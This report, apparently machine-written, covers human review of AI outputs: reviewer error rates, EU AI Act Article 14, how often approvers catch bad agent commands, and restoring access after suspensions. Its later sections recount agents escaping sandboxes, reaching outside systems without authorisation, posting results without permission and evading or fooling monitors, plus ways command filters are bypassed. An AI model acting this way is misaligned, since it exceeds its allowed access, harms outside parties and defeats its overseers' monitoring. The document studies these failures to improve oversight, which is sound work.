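| Correlation between misses | Bad answers that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer lets through three times as many bad answers as expected if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, the organisation pays for a second reviewer who catches nothing the first one missed.

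Two reviewers can make the same mistake even if they never talk to each other. Both may use the same outdated load forecast, read the same persuasive explanation, or apply the same faulty rule, as OpenSAFELY's checkers could have done with the counts of 5. Both could also become less careful in the same week through habituation, the decline in scrutiny after many harmless requests.

The utility can lower the correlation by giving its reviewers different work. One engineer could calculate the gap between the relays from the utility's records while another simulates faults, and neither should see the other's conclusion before recording their own. This arrangement is more demanding than the one Green, Kendal and colleagues recommend, in which the second checker looks only at outputs that the first has passed. They prefer theirs because it saves time, but acknowledge that it could make the second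 checker over-confident.

The rule for disagreements also affects how many bad answers are released. OpenSAFELY's *Reviewing the release request* lets a third checker supply the second approval if the first two disagree and nothing will satisfy the one who objects. Suppose a third reviewer decided every disagreement, and all three missed 20% of bad answers independently. The first two would both miss 4% of bad answers and split on another 32%. The third would wrongly approve a fifth of those, or 6.4%, bringing the total released to 10.4%, compared with 4% if the first two both had to approve. ICODA instead had a senior reviewer try to resolve disagreements, and exported results only if all reviewers then agreed.

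A stricter rule also blocks more good answers, as with the nine-tenths vote on an oracle's suggestions. If two independent reviewers must both approve an answer, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, together they block 19%. That is tolerable for a relay setting but would be harder to accept for urgent medical advice.

Software can serve as one of the two reviewers. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a tool that checks common statistics against a data service's rules before a person looks at them. Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish data service, ran the tool on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker, though the published case study gives no error rates. A program and a person probably make different kinds of mistake, which would make their errors less correlated. A second AI model is a less obvious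 choice because it may share the first model's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some human oversight of AI a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, in credit scoring and as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

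- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, and it doesn't generally require anyone to review each output before its release. An engineer who could reject relay settings but never looked at them would have the power it describes but provide no protection. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

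The article may not apply to the model in the relay example. A system that wrote settings to relays itself would plausibly be a safety component, but a text model that proposes values for a planning study, and has engineers check those values, fits the definition less well.

Article 14 requires review by two people in one case, remote biometric identification. An example is a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted suspects. The organisation using it may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner's face.

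The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check in some of the cases where a false match does the most damage, such as an arrest. Other parts of the Act still forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of such a match.

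The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and it accepts automatic log entries as a sufficient record of the separate checks. An organisation might therefore argue that it complies if the operator confirms a match and then passes it, marked "confirmed", to a colleague. This would closely resemble the primed checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed. A more careful organisation would show both people the two images without the system's score or each other's verdict.

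None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect mainly in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

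## How well do human approvers catch bad requests?

Every check described so far, including those that EU law will require, depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Two rates measure how well approvers do this: the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests they stop, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good requests they stop. Both are needed because an approver could get a perfect catch rate by refusing every request.

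The available measurements come from AI agents, mostly coding agents that ask permission before they run a command or change a file.

### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making a different setting, auto mode, the default on several of its plans. In auto mode, a classifier (software that sorts commands into safe and risky) does most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the trial it used to justify the change.

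A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

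Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Pairing a person with a program helps only if the person notices things the program doesn't. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If equally inattentive people had reviewed whatever auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than auto mode alone.

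Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and the company says business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Its announcement gives no false alarm rate for the trial, so some of auto mode's 89% might come from blocking commands too readily, including harmless ones. The testers also had little to lose by approving a command that would damage a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously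 dangerous, both of which should have raised their catch rate.

The company's figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in their users or tasks.

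Anthropic still recommends that people personally review any action by Claude that would make a high-stakes change to a live system. That advice makes sense only if they review these actions much more carefully than the testers reviewed theirs.

### Better results when bad requests are common

People did much better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions, given a plain description of each. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions but only about 6% of the required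 ones, which is a fair case for human review.

Some of their misses were differences of opinion. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven approved a public post revealing that the user was travelling.

In the other study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 12 approval decisions each. Half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next step, stopped 45% of the forbidden actions and 8% of the permitted ones.

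These catch rates are three to four times Anthropic's. One likely reason is that more than a third of the requests in Yan's study were bad, as were half of those in the other study, so participants soon had reason to look for problems. Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. They were also busy with a coding task, while the other participants only had to review requests. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Most requests from vetted engineers will be fine, so an approver at a real organisation will meet bad ones about as rarely as Anthropic's testers did. A catch rate measured on a set that is half bad is therefore probably too optimistic.

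### Do reviewers become less careful over months?

Habituation could also build up slowly over many separate reviews. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in the public records of open-source software projects. In these projects, AI coding agents propose changes, called pull requests, and people decide whether to accept them. The study covered 11,429 reviews, written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

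The researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. The approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The rise from the first half of each person's reviews to the second was only 6.7 points, because each half averages over a longer stretch. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth than in the first. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

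Yu and colleagues then compared this with human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. By June the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 points higher, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But this comparison uses monthly averages for the whole group, and too few reviewers had assessed enough code of both kinds for the researchers to track individuals.

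These observational data can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes, because nobody measured the quality of the code. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their work improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because they think reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. They take the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers inspected it less closely. But people usually comment when they find a problem, so better code would also attract fewer comments.

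The stronger evidence is that approval tracked each person's own experience more closely than the calendar date. An update to an agent reaches all reviewers at about the same time, so its effect should have followed the date. Experience and date are hard to separate completely, since everyone gains experience as the months pass.

### Showing approvers what will happen

A careful approver can still fail if the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it is authorising whatever code the script contains.

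These reports can't provide a catch rate, because people seldom report the bad commands they refuse. They do show that some failures have little to do with attention. For example, reading `python3 setup.py` more carefully would not have helped the approver.

Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's changes once the effects are visible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The user reads a list of files the agent would alter or delete, which is much easier to judge than a command. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still have rejected them. The tests don't show how many people would have spotted the damage in the list.

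Holding back an agent's changes doesn't protect secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether information about consequences helps people decide. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the last request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

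| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions stopped | Permitted actions stopped by mistake | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

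Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the plausible range was from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so it may have made no difference. False alarms also rose with each addition, which suggests that people caught some of the extra violations because they were more suspicious in general. Both groups with full information let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on a connection across several steps.

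The consequence statement's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor misses a violation, the approver gets a reassuring summary of a forbidden action.

The easiest lesson to apply from this study to query sessions is to show the approver the permitted purpose, the exact text and the source of each attachment together. An approver who sees only "relay question, load forecast attached" cannot tell if the forecast is last year's.

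### The capacity argument

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. Turan compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and inclined to keep clicking, and can approve a malicious action.

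The model behind the argument is simple. The chance that a reviewer correctly stops a dangerous request is

> r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every bad request up to C requests. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a bad one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

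Suppose C is 25, the reviewer starts fresh each morning, and one dangerous request is equally likely to arrive at any point in the day. With five requests, the reviewer is certain to stop it. With 500, the first 25 requests get full attention, the chance falls from 98% to 20% over the next 40, and the remaining 435 get 20% each. The average is

> (25 + 23.6 + 87) / 500 ≈ 27%

| Requests reviewed in a day | Chance of stopping the dangerous one |
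|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 27% |

This table doesn't yet show that reviewing five actions a day is safer, because the dangerous action may not be among the five. If the agent takes 500 actions, the other 495 go ahead without human review. Reviewing five is safer only if the software that selects them has more than a 27% chance of including the dangerous action. Picking five at random would include it 1% of the time.

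Turan simulated this trade-off with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if every action was sent for review, compared with 42% if only the riskiest 64% were sent. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 22% under the best setting.

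An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26% of routine actions to the reviewer stopped every attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

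Turan calculated these results from an assumed pattern of reviewer fatigue, without studying any people, and calls for a human study to measure the real pattern.

A light workload gives reviewers time to examine each request but doesn't ensure that they do. Anthropic's trial provides a rough check: the testers' catch rate fell as prompts accumulated, but it started at only about 17%, compared with the model's 100%. If a reviewer stopped 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, the average over 500 requests would be about 6%. Cutting the workload to five requests would nearly triple the catch rate, but 83% of dangerous requests would still get through.

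### Sorting requests into deny, allow and ask

The usual way to reduce approvers' workload is to let software decide the clear cases. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* applies deny rules first, and nothing can override them. Human approvers review only the requests that neither the deny rules nor the allow rules cover, so unanticipated kinds of request go to them by default.

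There is only weak evidence that sorting actions before human review improves people's decisions. For another group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and sent participants ten of them, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than those who had reviewed all 18. Reviewing the full set may not have been tiring enough for sorting to help.

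A third group wrote its own rules. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When asked about overreaching actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had reviewed every action without writing rules. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan added later recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

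Users also tend to loosen the rules. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main alternative, a sandbox that isolates the tool from the rest of the computer, as safe but demanding to maintain.

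Rules that match the wording of a command are also easy to get around. An agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file through a short Python program, and Zhong and colleagues found many reports of filters failing in such ways. People may also disagree about what the rules should say. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

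Sorting requests can't guarantee a manageable workload, because the number left for a person depends on how busy the agents are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fixed maximum number of requests for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. These are better ways to handle a backlog than asking the same reviewer to work faster.

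Before a supervised query session starts, the organisation has sent routine questions to ordinary models and forbidden some others, so the approver gets the requests that software couldn't settle. There should be few of these, but they will be relatively hard to judge.

### Rotation and breaks

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of an agent's work, and rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals by the same person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend enforced breaks and shifts, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI to maintain their skills.

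Neither paper tested these measures. Breaks seem sensible given the falling catch rate in Anthropic's trial, but confirming that they help would require showing that people catch more bad requests after a break than they would have without one.

Rotation also has a drawback in specialised work. A small utility might employ only two engineers who can judge a protection setting, and replacing a tired one with a rested colleague who can't read a fault study would probably make the reviews worse. It suits such a utility better to give both engineers breaks, limit how many requests they review each day, and have them work out some relay settings by hand each month.

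### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation can test its approvers by inserting requests it knows are bad and counting how many they stop. Anthropic did this once, on a large scale. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing it routinely and responding to a missed error with a break, a rotation or retraining. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying earlier near misses.

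In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks use approval records when classifying their agents. An agent would count as human-approved only if the logs show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people accept everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally planting incorrect proposals and intercepting them before they take effect.

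In the substation example, a tester could submit the relay question with last year's load forecast, which shows a peak still below 600 amperes. If the approver approves the request, the software stops it before it reaches the model. The tester should also track how many sound requests the approver sends back, since planted errors don't measure false alarms.

Catching a few planted errors is weak evidence that an approver is reliable. Someone who catches only 74% of errors will still catch all ten in a ten-error test about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To be 95% confident that an approver catches at least 95% of errors, the organisation needs to plant 59 errors and have the approver catch every one.

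Mitchell and colleagues warn that data on approvers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use it for other purposes. Approvers may also learn to recognise the planted errors and neglect other errors. It helps if the errors vary and come from someone who knows how real requests go wrong. Planted errors might make approvers more alert, since a bad request could arrive at any time, but none of these proposals includes evidence of this effect.

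### From coding agents to formal query sessions

An approver at a utility might see one formal request a week, so the decline Anthropic measured within a single session is unlikely to affect them much, though a slower decline could still occur. Half of the reviewers in Yu's study wrote about 17 reviews or fewer over several months, and approval rates rose even when the researchers weighted each person equally. If habituation caused that rise, it can develop without hundreds of requests a day.

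The approver in a query session also differs from a programmer using Claude Code, who wants the task finished and is delayed by every refusal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves a request shouldn't benefit from the approval, and the formal procedure already separates requester from approver. This separation should raise the catch rate, though none of these studies measured by how much. A junior engineer may still feel pressure to approve a senior colleague's requests.

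Formal approvers also have more time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the typical decision took less than 40 seconds even with a full log, whereas a protection engineer can spend half an hour comparing a request with the fault study. The hospital studies of double-checking suggest that the extra time helps only if the approver uses it to check the request independently.

The errors here are harder to see than the ones Anthropic's testers missed. Those commands were obviously dangerous, while a stale load forecast looks exactly like a current one until someone checks the date. An approver who handles fifty requests a year may also go years without seeing a bad one, and so get no practice at recognising it.

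The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor prediction for a trained engineer who reviews one request a week, and the real figure could be much higher. But the utility has no measured catch rate of its own, and it can't get one quickly from live sessions. If one request in ten were a planted error, it would take about twelve years to collect 59 of them. A faster method is a drill in which an approver judges a batch of old requests, some of them altered, over several days. The approver will know that it is a test and will probably look harder than usual, so the utility should treat the result as an upper limit on the catch rate it can expect on an ordinary day.

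## When is access restored after a session or an incident?

Once a relay setting is in service and the approval behind it has expired, the engineers need a re-access review before they can query the model again. After an uneventful session, this review is routine. Someone reads the log, accounts for the answers and renews the approval. After an incident, the organisation must also find out what went wrong and test a remedy before it restores access.

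### The routine review

The reviewer checks the log against the approval records and then accounts for every answer. Suppose the terminal logged twelve answers in a month, and the output reviewers recorded releasing seven, returning three and destroying one. The remaining answer may be a duplicate from a dropped connection, or somebody may have copied it from the store. The review is no longer routine, and access should stay closed until the reviewer knows which explanation is correct.

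The reviewer also has to find out how people used the released answers. If the approval covered only a planning study but a setting from those answers is now in a live relay, someone skipped the utility's change process, even though the session itself was in order.

Access should lapse unless somebody renews it. Each renewal should be a fresh decision, because one of the two engineers may have moved to another department or the provider may have replaced the model with a new version.

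Anthropic applied a similar rule to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month from April. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to be certified again before it entered another training run. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the automated flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A utility could require a written reason for each dismissal, as it does for each approval.

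### What a return after an incident needs

Suppose one of the utility's other relays, set with the model's help, disconnects a healthy line. The utility suspends its query sessions and looks for the cause. A useful finding would be specific enough to act on, such as that the request included last year's load forecast and the approver never checked the date, rather than just "human error". The engineers might instead find that the model's setting was sound but a field engineer mistyped it, in which case suspending the sessions would not prevent a repeat.

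The utility then needs to test its fix. If the fix makes the approval software reject old forecasts, a tester can resubmit the original request and see whether the software stops it. That test shows little about other failures, so the tester should also try an outdated fault study.

One named person should decide when to restore access, and it shouldn't be the requester, who is waiting to use the model. The utility should choose the decision-maker before any incident, while nobody has a stake in the outcome.

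Access can then return in stages, for example starting with one engineer who asks only planning questions. Each stage needs a rule for when to suspend access again. OpenAI introduced a stopping rule for its own research in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

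### Four suspensions in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which acted outside its set limits during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, studied the failures and built new tests from them. Its staff found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to retain them. They also added a monitor that reads the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

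Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited internal access. By the time it published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

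The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. The user, who wants the task finished, may resume the session after deciding that the alarm was false.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

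Anthropic had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards had to commit to a list of practices, such as verifying the isolation before every evaluation and stating in each prompt what the model may touch. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

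By 31 August both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review before they could resume, and others needed an improved classifier. Anthropic made all of these decisions itself.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It tightened network restrictions and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

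The public learned that OpenAI had resumed frontier AI training from an announcement on 23 October, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit.

On 12 June, after reports that people had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, according to Mondaq. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed a limited set of vetted users to access Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then began restoring access worldwide.

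De Mooy counts the shutdown as 19 days, while other accounts give 18. Both figures fit the dates of 12 June to 30 June, since the total is 19 if both the first and last days are counted and 18 if only one of them is.

Vetted users regained access to the version with fewer safeguards before the public regained access to the version with more, so the department evidently relied at first on who the users were. Mondaq's analysis reports that Anthropic worked with officials on their concerns and updated its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship, but identifies no change to the safeguards.

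| Suspension | Who stopped access | What changed before the return | Who allowed the return | Outside check before the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI | New tests, further training, a monitor for whole sessions | OpenAI | None reported |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Anthropic | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | Anthropic | None reported |
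| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Tighter networks, attacks by its own agents, repairs | OpenAI | None reported |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Work with officials, few details public | Commerce Department | The department itself |

### Were the conditions for return set beforehand?

The two companies' own accounts of the first two suspensions don't mention setting a standard before testing their remedies, and neither do the press reports on OpenAI's September pause. De Mooy complains that customers lost a critical supplier in the Fable suspension without published criteria or "a defined path for reinstatement".

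A standard set before OpenAI's replay test would have settled how to rate one of the actions that the company's new safeguards missed. The action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and did no damage. Its severity is low judged by the result, but less clearly low judged by what the model tried to do. A team that has waited weeks for its model has a reason to prefer the lower rating.

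Both companies have set conditions for returning to normal work on other occasions. When Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier projects. Most had met them by early summer. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, OpenAI had reviewed its halted research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

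### Returning before the cause is known

Anthropic resumed most of its work while still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Its first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

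The early return is still defensible, because isolation and real-time blocking should work regardless of why a model acts as it does. But the models still had the fault. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the second figure because the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. If that figure is roughly right, the early return depended on containment, which Anthropic's own tests had recently shown is easy to misconfigure.

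In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studied the Hugging Face incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because the agents will be much more capable six months later.

### What a clean log can miss

The log of a query session doesn't record what happens beyond the terminal, so it can miss some of the session's effects. Before its suspension, OpenAI's long-horizon model posted a research result on a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The result was a harmless improvement in training small language models. If it had been a method of attack, OpenAI's log would have shown that the post was opened and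 soon closed, but not who had read it.

The log may also be incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had since repaired every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs. On its list of publications, METR argues that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their recording tools as carefully as critical security systems.

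A search can miss incidents even when the log is complete. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling files for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

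A reviewer can also read the right passage and fail to recognise the fault. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, using transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The monitor missed the incident that most concerned the company because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A reviewer can reduce this risk by examining the actions and their effects before reading the model's reasons, as in the output review.

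Records on this scale are far too long for people to read in full, so they have to leave some of the reading to machines. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents to digest the record, Axios reported, and one of those agents had taken part in the incident.

A little arithmetic shows how much a run of clean reviews is worth. If a share *f* of sessions contains a fault, and the reviewer recognises a share *d* of the faults, the chance that *n* independent sessions all look clean is

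> P(all clean) = (1 − d × f)ⁿ

Suppose one session in twenty has a fault. If the reviewer recognises every fault, fifty sessions will all look clean only about 8% of the time, so a clean record is fairly good evidence that faults are rarer than one in twenty. That chance rises to about 60% if the reviewer recognises only one fault in five, which makes the same record very weak evidence. An organisation that renews access because of a clean history therefore needs to know roughly what share of faults its reviewers recognise. It can estimate this by planting faults in old logs and counting how many the reviewers find.

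### The companies' case for returning quickly

Suspensions are expensive and delay research. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's monitoring requires extra computation equal to an estimated 20% of the usage it covers. Because taking a whole research system offline also stops safety work, OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the secured environments first.

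OpenAI also argues that limited use provides evidence. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company learns some things only by letting a few people use the model under close monitoring, with the ability to stop again. The long-horizon model supports this argument, since its failures appeared in use after the existing tests had missed them. The argument supports a small, reversible return to use more than it supports restarting the largest training runs.

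Suspensions can also harm customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* noted that the June suspension came just as Anthropic was widening access to Mythos. The founder of one email security company said access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access.

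### The case for outside review

In the three suspensions that the companies began themselves, each company investigated its own failure, chose its own remedy and judged whether it worked. The public heard about it later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed its pauses in the same post in which it announced that most of the work had resumed. Critics quoted in a CNBC report, reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis.

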